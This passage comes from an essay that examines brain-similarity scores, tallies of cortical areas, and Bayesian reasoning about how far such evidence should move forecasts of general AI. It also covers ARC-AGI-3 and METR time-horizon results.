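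Critics have questioned whether similar effort implies similar algorithms, and whether the amount of text a model writes is a good measure of its effort. Arthur notes that on some tasks, meaningless filler can help a model about as much as written reasoning. Arthur claims only that the same problems demand more effort from both models and brains, not that the two share a mechanism. Different mechanisms can produce similar patterns of effort, just as two very different calculators would both take longer over a longer sum.

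Brain recordings provide much less evidence. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) uses EEG to compare language models with people during abstract reasoning. Abstract reasoning is the right kind of task, but EEG can't reliably separate the multiple-demand network from the regions around it.

Another approach looks for something like the multiple-demand network inside a model. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) presents Topo-Omni, a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of tissue. The researchers gave it the kinds of contrast that neuroscientists use to locate networks in people, and measured how strongly groups of units preferred one condition:

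d′ = (average response to condition A − average response to condition B) / typical spread of the responses

The value was 1.39 for units that preferred meaningful sentences to made-up words, 0.54 for units that preferred multi-step arithmetic to questions about stories, and 0.15 for units that responded to other people's thoughts. It is interesting that these groups appeared, because Topo-Omni's training included no brain data or category labels. However, arithmetic differs from stories in subject as well as difficulty. The human network is named for its response to hard tasks of many kinds, and a preference for arithmetic can't establish that a group of units responds the same way.

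### Predicting the whole cortex during a film

Whole-brain prediction models seem to provide the missing test of these regions, because they cover the frontal and parietal lobes. While a person watches a film, a scanner records activity in 1,000 patches of cortex every 1.49 seconds, and the model predicts those readings from the film's pictures, sound and dialogue. The model's score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over the patches.

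d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, won the Algonauts challenge against more than 260 teams. They ran each film through three existing AI models, one each for text, sound and video, and trained a transformer on the brain recordings to turn the results into predictions. Averaging 1,000 versions of this system gave a score of 0.32 on an unseen season of *Friends* and 0.21 on six new films, ranging from 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film. By November 10, 2026, the top score for new films on the public leaderboard was 0.255, from an entry by Zhang and colleagues.

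TRIBE's average score rises to 0.54 after correction for noise. The paper describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the score must be squared to give a share of variance, which is closer to 30%.

These scores measure the whole prediction system, much of which was trained on brain recordings. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the transformer, TRIBE's score fell from 0.31 to 0.23. *MultiFlow* (Bui, Vo and colleagues, 2026) raised the score on *Friends* from 0.27 to 0.32 by changing how the system learned to make predictions, without changing the AI models that processed the films. A rising leaderboard score is therefore poor evidence that AI models are becoming more like the brain.

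Corsico, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *The ISLab Solution to the Algonauts Challenge 2025*, give separate scores for seven large networks of the cortex. Their entry came eighth, and these are its results on *Friends*:

| Network | Correlation | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.390 | 15% |
| Dorsal attention | 0.310 | 10% |
| Default mode | 0.275 | 8% |
| Frontoparietal control | 0.231 | 5% |
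| Somatomotor (includes hearing) | 0.229 | 5% |
| Ventral attention | 0.220 | 5% |
| Limbic | 0.113 | 1% |
| Whole cortex | 0.267 | 7% |

The frontoparietal control network has the most obvious overlap with the multiple-demand network, though the two aren't identical. The model predicted about a third as much of the variance there as in the visual network. Other teams found a similar pattern. Bui and colleagues' predictions were most accurate towards the back and sides of the brain and became less accurate towards the front. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025), by the research group MedARC, reports good predictions in the lateral prefrontal cortex but weaker ones in parts of the dorsal and frontoparietal attention networks.

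Some of these differences come from the recordings. The scores in the table aren't corrected for noise, and fMRI picks up a poor signal from some limbic areas. After correcting for noise, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE's accuracy was fairly even across the cortex and highest in hearing and language areas. Low raw scores at the front of the brain therefore don't prove that current models are missing something there, though even high corrected scores wouldn't prove that the models had captured planning.

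### Why a frontal response to a film isn't planning

Frontal areas respond to a sitcom even though a person can follow it without solving any problems, and a model can learn to predict those responses. For example, the areas may become more active when a new character speaks or the plot turns. A model that detects those events can predict the response without being able to plan a journey or find the rule behind a list of numbers.

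The MedARC results suggest that the film's content matters. Predictions were noticeably weaker for *Life*, a nature documentary without human characters or a storyline, and the drop was especially clear in visual and frontoparietal areas. The drop would be hard to explain if the model had captured some general process of thought that people use whatever they are watching.

The noise ceiling hides the problem. To estimate it, d'Ascoli and colleagues used two films that each participant had watched twice, and counted as explainable only the activity that was similar both times. Suppose that 20% of the variation in a frontal area's signal follows the film, 30% comes from the viewer's own plans and stray thoughts, and 50% is noise from the scanner. The thoughts differ from one viewing to the next, so the two recordings correlate at only 0.20. A perfect model of the film-driven part would have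 this correlation with either recording:

√0.20 ≈ 0.45

That is 100% of the ceiling, yet the model has predicted none of the viewer's planning. The method treats private thought as noise.

The AI models used for these predictions don't need to be good at solving problems. In TRIBE, text was the best single predictor across large parts of the parietal and prefrontal lobes, and the text features came from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model released in 2024. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-Omni that differ only in their final training, one of them trained to reason at length. Both scored 0.347 on *Friends*, differing by about 0.00002. Neither the models nor the viewers had a problem to solve during the episodes, so the comparison didn't test the extra reasoning ability.

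TRIBE v2 comes closer to a controlled test. Its developers used it to simulate classic experiments and recovered the areas that respond to faces, places, bodies, written words and speech. But these experiments concern perception and language. The five main patterns in the model's final layer corresponded to hearing, language, visual motion, the default mode network and the visual system. The multiple-demand network was not among them, which is unsurprising because the model was trained on data from people watching and listening.

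A relevant test would record activity in the frontal and parietal areas while people solve many kinds of problem, give AI models the same problems, and check the predictions of brain activity on kinds of problem left out of the fit. It would also have to control for difficulty. The multiple-demand network responds more to harder problems, so a single number, such as how long people take on each problem, might predict much of its activity. A reasoning model's token count already correlates with those times. The model could therefore score well without solving the problems as people do, just as sentence length and position scored well in the language experiments.

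## Is counting off cortical areas a sound way to forecast?

A forecaster who accepts that AI has matched the visual cortex and the language network, but not yet the frontal regions, might measure the distance to general AI by counting the parts that remain. Several people have drawn up such tallies, but none used them to work out a date. Any date would depend on how the forecaster counted the parts.

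### Three tallies

Alan Thompson, who advises companies and governments on AI, drew a chart in 2021 for his web page *AI + the human brain*. It divides the brain into four lobes, the cerebellum and the brain stem, and lists AI systems that had made progress on each part's functions. It puts CLIP beside the occipital lobe, which handles vision, and robots from Toyota and Boston Dynamics beside the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Thompson called the progress levels a "best guess" and warned that even a green battery icon didn't mean 100% completion. He has since archived the page as out of date.

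His chart lists GPT-3 beside both the frontal lobe, for planning and decisions, and the parietal lobe, for reading. If one language model can be progress on two lobes at once, the lobes aren't separate engineering tasks.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, graded individual functions as well developed, partially developed or underexplored. In the chapter reprinted in RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents*, only visual recognition, language, hearing and simple reflexes get the top grade. Planning, attention and motor coordination get the middle grade, and mental flexibility, lifelong learning, emotion and internal drives get the lowest. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the same three levels. Both surveys offer the grades as a guide to research topics, and neither uses them to predict when general AI will arrive.

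The third tally comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him which part of human intelligence AI had most failed to reproduce. Karpathy compared the transformer to cortical tissue, because both can learn from almost any kind of data, and a model's written reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex. He thought these parallels might count as "little checkmarks".

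Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, did a bit of what the basal ganglia do when they select actions. But he saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the hippocampus, which forms memories of events, or to the amygdala, which he associated with emotions and instincts. He thought AI could perhaps do without a cerebellum.

| Brain part | Thompson, 2021 | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Karpathy, October 2025 |
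|---|---|---|---|
| Visual areas | CLIP, Wudao 2.0 | Recognition well developed, scene understanding partial | Ticked, with the rest of the cortex |
| Prefrontal cortex | GPT-3, MuZero (for the whole frontal lobe) | Planning partial, flexibility underexplored | Ticked |
| Basal ganglia | Not listed | Partial | Partly there |
| Hippocampus | Not listed | Underexplored | Missing |
| Amygdala | Not listed | Underexplored | Missing |
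| Cerebellum | Toyota and Boston Dynamics robots | Coordination partial, timing underexplored | Perhaps unnecessary |

Karpathy called the analogies imperfect and doubted that engineers should be trying to build an analogue of the brain. He also didn't base his estimate of a decade on them. He gave it much earlier in the interview, before anyone mentioned brain parts, and drew on about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI. The remaining problems seemed to him solvable but hard, and when he averaged all this out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

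Karpathy's estimate of a decade also reflects the AI of October 2025, when he complained that coding agents had been little help with an unusual program he had just written. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the estimate is not a current forecast.

Whether a brain area is counted as having an AI equivalent can depend heavily on who is counting, as with the hippocampus. Thompson's page quotes DeepMind researchers who in 2022 compared the hippocampus to a transformer's context window, the text that a model can refer to while it answers. By that comparison, every transformer already has something like a hippocampus. Karpathy compares the context window to working memory instead, and says models lack the process, probably during sleep, that turns a day's events into lasting knowledge. Both descriptions of the models are accurate, but they lead to different counts because the hippocampus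 does more than one job.

### One state of progress, five forecasts

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has matched 60 of the 180 areas on one side of Glasser and colleagues' map, and that this took 12 years. If the pace stays the same:

years left = years so far × areas left ÷ areas matched

12 × 120 ÷ 60 = 24 years

The same achievements can also be counted on the map that Korbinian Brodmann published in the early twentieth century, which has about 50 areas. Brodmann's areas are mostly larger, so the 60 matched patches might fit inside ten of them. That would leave 40 areas, and the forecast would become 12 × 40 ÷ 10 = 48 years.

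A forecaster could also measure cortical surface instead of counting areas. If the matched areas are larger than average and cover 45% of the cortex, the remaining 55% would take about 15 years. Areas differ greatly in size. Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* puts the visual area V1 at 200 million neurons. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so the average over 360 areas is about 44 million. Even if Cannell's figure covers both hemispheres, V1 has 100 million neurons in each, more than twice the average.

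The forecast depends just as much on the starting date. A forecaster who thinks the work began ten years earlier spreads the same 60 areas over 22 years, which raises the forecast from 24 years to 44. If general AI needs only 90 of the 180 areas, just 30 are left.

| Method of counting | Matched | Left | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasser's map | 60 areas | 120 areas | 24 |
| Brodmann's map | 10 areas | 40 areas | 48 |
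| Surface | 45% | 55% | 15 |
| Glasser's map, with a start ten years earlier | 60 areas | 120 areas | 44 |
| Glasser's map, with only 90 areas needed | 60 areas | 30 areas | 6 |

AI can do exactly the same things in every row.

Neuroscientists haven't agreed on which map of the cortex is best, so choosing one won't settle the matter. In *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, Nieuwenhuys and Glasser (2024) compared Glasser's map with one that Nieuwenhuys and a colleague had drawn from the pattern of insulated nerve fibres in the cortex. Both maps have 180 areas per hemisphere, but Nieuwenhuys and Glasser found only 61 places where the maps corresponded. At many of those places, one area on Glasser's map corresponded to a group of areas on the other.

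Brodmann's area 19, part of the visual cortex, is divided into 13 areas on Glasser's map and 17 on the second map. Only one of the 17 clearly matches one of the 13. In the temporal lobe, the anatomists found only two places where the maps matched. That lobe contains much of the language network and of the pathway for recognising objects, so it includes many of the areas a forecaster would be most likely to tick off. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser also no longer trust part of the second map's frontal lobe, where they think several areas are much too wide.

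Other common maps are coarser or finer. *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* uses three, with 31, 74 and 180 regions per hemisphere. *Optimizing network neuroscience computation of individual differences in human spontaneous brain activity* describes an atlas with ten versions, ranging from 100 to 1,000 patches across both hemispheres. The forecast changes when a map divides the matched regions more finely than the rest, as Glasser's map does with area 19. If a finer map splits every region into the same number of parts, the matched share and the forecast stay the same.

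The forecaster must also decide what counts as a match. Höfling and colleagues' results showed that a model can reach the brain-to-brain score under linear predictivity but fall well short of it under representational similarity analysis.

Even with an agreed map and standard, researchers have little reason to expect AI models to match a steady number of areas per year. Karpathy told Patel that he rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and quickly halved its error using 33 years of better algorithms. To improve it further, he needed ten times as much data, and then more computing. He expects progress to keep coming from data, hardware, software and algorithms together. Improvements like these help with many tasks at once, so models might match several new areas in the same year.

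The map also doesn't show which part to work on next. Karpathy recalled that once networks could recognise images, some researchers felt they had checked off the visual cortex and turned to the rest of the brain. They trained agents to play Atari games, and Karpathy worked on one that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thinks this was much too early. The agents learned almost nothing from random clicking because they lacked the knowledge that language models later supplied.

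### What does a single area do?

Counting areas works best if each area has one function. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories to see how a simple decision involves the whole brain (*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). Each mouse turned a wheel to centre an image that appeared on the left or right of a screen. The probes covered 279 brain areas and recorded more than 600,000 neurons or small clusters of neurons.

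Signals about the image appeared first in the visual areas, then spread to regions of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up gradually and also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain. Information about the image stayed in a narrower set of regions, so the brain isn't uniform in what it represents. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) had a similar result with a different task, where they could work out the details of a mouse's licking movements from neurons in more than 20 regions.

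A signal in an area doesn't prove that the decision depends on that area. Meshulam and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which silencing regions that seemed to be involved sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Recordings may therefore exaggerate how many areas a decision depends on. But the silencing experiments are an equal problem for counting areas, because an area that an animal can do without for some task isn't clearly required for that task.

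A few lines of code could do the mouse's task by finding which side of the screen the image is on, remembering which side has been more common lately, and turning the wheel. A forecaster would then have to decide how many of the 279 areas to tick off for that program. Ticking every area that takes part in the task would mean ticking nearly all of them, which is absurd because the mouse uses the same areas for everything else it does. Ticking an area only when AI can do all of its work would require a list of that work, which doesn't exist for most of the cortex.

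Wang (2026), in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, argues that widespread signals are compatible with specialisation if the specialised unit is a module of several areas. Working memory would have one such module and decision-making another. This explains the evidence better than assigning one job to each area, but it doesn't make counting off areas a sound way to forecast. The prefrontal cortex, which Wang connects with learning, reasoning, planning and control of behaviour, would belong to many modules, and AI might have matched some of them and not others.

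Wang also doubts the usual way of pairing a network with the brain, which assigns each visual area the layer that fits it best. In the study he discusses, the order of the assigned layers correlated with the anatomical order of the areas at about 0.6, so one order accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other. Wang calls the method "at best descriptive". Even a poor network has some layer that fits V4 better than its other layers do, so the method can pair every area with a layer even if none of them fits well.

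He would prefer models based on the brain's wiring diagram, in which each part stands for a known area from the start. That would solve the pairing problem, but researchers would still have to test whether the part labelled V4 does what V4 does.

### If the cortex runs one learning algorithm

The count also assumes that each area needs its own invention. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested instead that every region of the cortex carries out the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of what it connects to. He had noticed that the same layers, cell types and connections recur throughout the cortex, with differences so subtle that anatomists can't always agree on them.

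*How uniform is the neocortex?*, a 2020 review, collects the evidence. In the best-known experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex and let the animals see, though not as well as normal. Blind people who navigate by echoes use their visual cortex to interpret the sounds, and others use it to read Braille. The review also describes a man who had the left half of his brain removed at age five, which by a count of areas was half of his cortex. He grew up to have above-average intelligence, finished college and held a steady job.

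Cannell argued in 2015 that if the cortex is one general learner, its training data decides what each part becomes. A general learner becomes a visual system if trained on images, or a speech recogniser if trained on speech. He thought V1, though large, needed no more design information than any other area, because the genome can build a large area by repeating a simple pattern. He concluded that general AI might arrive around the time networks reached the scale of the brain, and that it "may appear suddenly".

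Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a similar answer in a November 2023 interview that Thompson reproduces. The interviewer asked whether transformers could do the work of all the brain's specialised regions. Sutskever described children who lose half of their brain to epilepsy surgery and grow up with the usual regions in the other half. He also mentioned the rewired ferrets, and took both cases as support for using "one big uniform architecture".

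On this view, the 60 ticks in the invented example represent one invention that engineers have applied 60 times. The other 120 areas would need suitable data, training goals and computing power, but not a new idea for each. They might all be ticked off within a few years of each other, and the pace of the first 60 would be a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

The opposing view is that different areas have different innate machinery. *How uniform is the neocortex?* explains how this could fit the ferret experiment. Cortical areas might carry several built-in programs and switch on the visual one when visual signals arrive, much as stem cells start out alike and turn into different tissues depending on their surroundings. The auditory cortex would then become visual without any general learning algorithm.

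The first commenter on Cannell's essay raised further objections. Specialised regions appear in much the same places across people, and even across species. Damage to one region can cause a specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, and recovery is often incomplete. Many mammals can do complex things at birth. The commenter thought general learning might be an inefficient backup for when specialised regions fail.

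Cannell answered that brain damage can't decide the question, because a learned skill also has to be stored somewhere, and damage there would destroy it too. That is a good reply, but he went too far in calling the rewiring evidence decisive for the cortex. The ferrets and the blind echolocators show that one sensory area can take over for another. Planning may be different, and nobody has shown that auditory cortex would learn to plan if it had the prefrontal cortex's connections.

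Success in AI has made the single-algorithm view more plausible. One general method, training a network on large amounts of data, worked for images, speech and the board game Go, even though many people had expected these problems to need very different solutions. This shows that general learning algorithms exist and are powerful, but not that the cortex uses one.

The same 2020 review suggests that differing views on this question are a major reason why experts disagree about when general AI will arrive. According to the review, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg thought that deep networks might replicate what the cortex does, and since 2009 he had predicted human-level AI in the 2020s. The psychologist Gary Marcus stressed that the cortex has hundreds of distinct areas and expected general AI in 20 to 50 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought deep learning was incapable of real perception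 and put general AI more than a century away.

Steven Byrnes also thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, but he rejects Cannell's optimism about current networks. He thinks this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence and that nobody has found it. In his view, language models lack it and will never become general AI, however much computing they use. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that needs far less computing and improves very quickly. If he is right, the true count of cortical areas matched so far is zero, and it will stay there until a single discovery brings them all within reach.

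Investors are funding searches for such an algorithm. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* quotes the pitch of Flourish, a company that wants to match the brain's learning efficiency and power use.

Byrnes expected events to settle the question fairly soon. He said, for example, that language models would never found a company and build it into a large business without human help. If one did, that would be strong evidence against his view.

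So we could see the same 60 ticks whether engineers already have the algorithm or have missed it completely, and the number 120 doesn't matter in either case.

Counting makes more sense if each area needs a separate invention, but the forecast then depends on how hard each one is. Suppose that 100 of the remaining 120 areas would take a month each and the other 20 would take three years each. Working through them one at a time would take about 68 years, compared with 24 by the simple count of five areas a year. The error is greatest near the end. With 179 areas matched, the simple count gives about ten weeks to go, even if nobody knows how to start on the last area.

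### What a map of the cortex leaves out

Counting 180 out of 180 cortical areas would still leave out everything beneath the cortex. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, thinks this is where AI has fallen behind. He made the case to Patel in December 2025, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

Most AI systems learn from a simple goal, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific goals, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages. These goals act as a curriculum and may help explain why people learn so much from so little data.

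His account builds on Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The steering part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and has its own simple senses. If a small, dark thing skitters towards you, an innate circuit makes you flinch. Part of the amygdala then learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just beforehand. Because the cortex has a concept of spiders, you will also react when somebody tells you there is one on your back. Evolution had to supply the flinch and a way to learn to predict it, but not the meaning of the word "spider".

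Marblestone's evidence comes from surveys of cell types, especially in mice. The cortex has a fairly repetitive set, while the steering regions have many more unusual types, perhaps thousands, as one might expect if their wiring is largely innate. This difference also somewhat supports the idea of a general learner in the cortex. But he admits that nobody knows how most of these cells connect or what they do, and he calls his view a hunch. The surveys also don't show that AI needs an equivalent of the steering regions.

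If he is right, counting by size would be especially misleading. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* quotes Byrnes's estimate that more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, which would leave less than a tenth for the steering part. A forecaster could check off nine tenths of the brain and still miss the whole system that determines what the rest should learn.

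The missing part may also be quick to build once somebody understands it. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so even a thousand of them would take up little space. This would help explain how a small genome can specify a capable brain. But nobody yet knows how to write those lines, and working that out could take a year or several decades.

AI developers can also choose their own rewards. In mathematics, they can have a model attempt a problem hundreds of times and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. Karpathy complained that this rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, and compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw", though he also said that earlier methods were much worse. An inefficient substitute for the brain's reward system may be good enough if computing is cheap.

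### A list of gaps

The tallies are more useful as lists of things to check. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training AI on brain recordings, makes the best argument for consulting the brain at all: any human ability that AI lacks must exist somewhere in the human brain. Going through the brain part by part can therefore remind a forecaster of abilities that popular benchmarks leave out. For example, Karpathy's question about the hippocampus leads directly to the fact that models in 2025 didn't keep learning from one day to the next, which someone who looked only at exam results might have missed.

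Each item then has to become a test of what a system can do:

| Brain part | A test it suggests |
|---|---|
| Hippocampus | After a month on one project, does the system still use what it learned in the first week? |
| Prefrontal cortex | When the rule of a task changes without warning, how quickly does it adapt? |
| Basal ganglia | How many rewarded attempts does it need to learn a new skill? |
| Steering regions | Can it tell which of its experiences are worth learning from, without instructions? |

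Psychologists already have a version of the second test. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Wang describes, a person matches cards by colour or shape and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without notice. An AI system can take the same test, and its result doesn't depend on which layer best fits the prefrontal cortex.

General AI won't need every item on the list. In the chapter that RealKM reprints, Liu and colleagues say that the aim isn't necessarily to copy every part of human cognition, and they point out that a chatbot has no blood pressure to regulate. They give the lowest grade to AI's internal drives, such as the counterpart of hunger, but they also warn that giving AI its own motivation could be dangerous. Developers might therefore leave that gap open deliberately.

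*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two goals that counting areas conflates. "Structural" general AI would reproduce the brain's structure, or find an equivalent, so that it could acquire knowledge and develop abilities as people do. "Functional" general AI would only have to perform a wide range of tasks as well as knowledgeable people. An unmatched cortical area is a gap for the structural goal, but for the functional goal, which most forecasts are about, it matters only if some task depends on it and AI has no other way to do that task.

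AI may not need to copy the brain's way of storing memories. An agent can write notes to a file and search them the next morning, which is nothing like what the hippocampus does overnight. If that lets it work on a project for months without losing track, a forecaster can count memory as solved even though nobody has reproduced the hippocampus.

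## How far should a similarity score move a forecast?

A forecaster who tests abilities directly can still take similarity scores into account, and the likelihood ratio determines how much weight they deserve. Let "near" mean that general AI arrives within ten years and "far" that it takes longer, and start at even odds. Now suppose a new model gets a high score. If a high score has a 95% chance of appearing when general AI is near and a 90% chance when it is far, then:

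likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06

chance of "near" = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51.4%

The score has moved the forecast by 1.4 percentage points. If it were three times as probable in the near case as in the far case, the forecast would move to 75%. These probabilities are invented, like the others in the worked examples below, because nobody has measured the real ones. The effect also depends on where the forecaster starts:

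| Starting chance of "near" | After a ratio of 1.06 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 43% |
| 50% | 51% | 75% |
| 80% | 81% | 92% |

The chance of a high score in the far case limits the ratio. If that chance is 90%, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, even if the forecaster is certain that general AI would come with high scores. A forecast that starts at even odds could then rise to at most 52.6%. A ratio of 3 requires a score that models would reach no more than a third of the time if general AI were far off.

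Current scores don't meet that condition. To justify the larger ratio, a score would have to stay low for systems that lack something general AI needs, even if they do everything else well. It would have to keep rising among strong models, where today's scores are mostly flat. Simple properties of the stimulus, such as sentence length, must not be enough to reproduce it. It would also have to add information beyond the ability tests the forecaster has already seen.

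### Three cases

Suppose a new vision model reaches the noise ceiling for inferior temporal cortex (IT). Vision models have already reached the brain-to-brain score in most of the visual regions that researchers have tested, so we should expect another such result whether general AI is near or far. If the result has a 98% chance of occurring when general AI is near and a 97% chance when it is far, a 50% forecast that it is near rises to only 50.3%. The first good fits, in 2013 and 2014, deserved a larger update because few people knew that a network trained only to label photographs would predict IT, but a forecaster who knows about those results has already taken them into account.

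Next, suppose a language model scores a few points higher on the language network than its predecessor did. The gain may come from the measurement, for example because the researchers had more recordings or a better way of turning activations into predictions. Say that this happens half the time in either case. The rest of the time, the model itself produces a gain with a probability of 20% if general AI is near and 10% if it is far. The total chance of seeing a gain is then:

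near: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

far: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The ratio is 1.09, which moves the forecast to 52.2%. If the forecaster could confirm that both models were tested on the same recordings with the same regression, the ratio would be 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and the forecast would move to 67%. Even that shift is too large, because the Pythia models became much better at reasoning while their brain scores stayed flat.

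The third case is an experiment on the multiple-demand network. A model solves problems of a kind it has never seen, and its activity predicts the network's activity in people solving the same problems. The researchers find the units responsible for the prediction and switch them off. The model then fails at new problems but still writes grammatical sentences, and switching off the same number of other units does little harm. This would be much better evidence than a correlation alone, because it connects the matching units to an ability, much as lesion studies connect the multiple-demand network to fluid intelligence.

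Say the whole result has a 45% chance if general AI is near and a 15% chance if it is far. The ratio is 3, but most of it comes from the model's success on the problems:

| Finding | Chance if near | Chance if far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves the new problems | 0.90 | 0.375 | 2.4 |
| Given that, the matching units exist and the model needs them | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 |

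A forecaster who had tested the model on the problems beforehand would already be at 71%. The brain recordings and the removal of units would raise that by about four percentage points.

### Why a low score is weak evidence too

In the first example, a low score would move the forecast far more than a high score. If high scores have a 95% chance in the near case and a 90% chance in the far case, low scores have chances of 5% and 10%. A low score would then halve the odds and lower the forecast from 50% to 33%, while a high score would raise it by only 1.4 points. The two moves balance out on average because low scores are rare.

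But low scores aren't rare among the most capable models. An image network can beat people at labelling photographs and fit IT no better than a small, much older network, because a capable system doesn't need to resemble a brain. Noisy recordings can also give a good model a low score. So 95% is too high for the near case if the question is about the leading systems. If the chance of a high score is instead 70% in the near case and 65% in the far case, a high score moves the forecast only from 50% to 51.9%, and a low score moves it only to 46.2%.

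### Ten scores are not ten pieces of evidence

Published comparisons often report many datasets at once, which makes it tempting to multiply the ratios. Ten scores with a ratio of 1.06 each would move the forecast from 50% to about 63%, and four scores with a ratio of 3 would move it to almost 99%. This is only correct if the scores are independent once the forecaster has fixed which hypothesis is true. The general rule for two scores, A and B, is:

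ratio for A and B = ratio for A × P(B | A, near) / P(B | A, far)

The last part is the ratio for B given that A has happened. If B comes from the same model, a similar regression and similar photographs, a high A makes a high B very likely whether general AI is near or far. If three datasets each have a ratio of 1.5 on their own, multiplying the ratios gives 3.4 and a forecast of 77%. But if, once the first score is known, each later score has a 95% chance of being high in the near case and a 93% chance in the far case, the combined ratio is only 1.57 and the forecast is 61%.

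There is a rough formula for how much independent evidence a set of similar scores contains:

effective number of scores = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of scores and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Scores from eight datasets whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent scores.

Similarity scores can depend heavily on one another. Brain-Score's original V4 and IT recordings came from the same two monkeys looking at the same images. The 2021 language study used three datasets, but splitting the sentences at random leaked information from the training data into the test data in all of them, so their agreement couldn't expose the mistake. Testing more models has the same limitation when the models share a design and training data. A second score adds most when it could easily have come out differently, for instance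 because another team used a new task, a new recording method and a stricter measure.

### What direct tests recorded in 2026

Scores on direct tests of ability changed much faster in 2026 than similarity scores did. One such test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize foundation. Players get no instructions and have to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve every game. When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led an early ranking with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models.

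By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same list gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6, from July, but the list mixes different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard setup, with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

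The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup. Scores in that setup therefore rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still a very large increase.

The test setup can affect a model's score more than how long the model thinks. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI had found something similar in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Direct tests therefore share a weakness with similarity scores, because either kind of score can rise when someone changes the method.

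But the result also provides information about ability that no similarity score does. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but not proof of general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Models now score near 100% in the adapted setup, so the test can no longer distinguish between them there, much as a brain dataset stops being useful once models reach its noise ceiling.

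### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to connect to a forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as:

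P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR measures the horizon on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check, so the horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in that time. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so they are closer to a new hire's times than to those of somebody who has worked on a project for years. Results also vary a lot between tasks near a two-hour horizon. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

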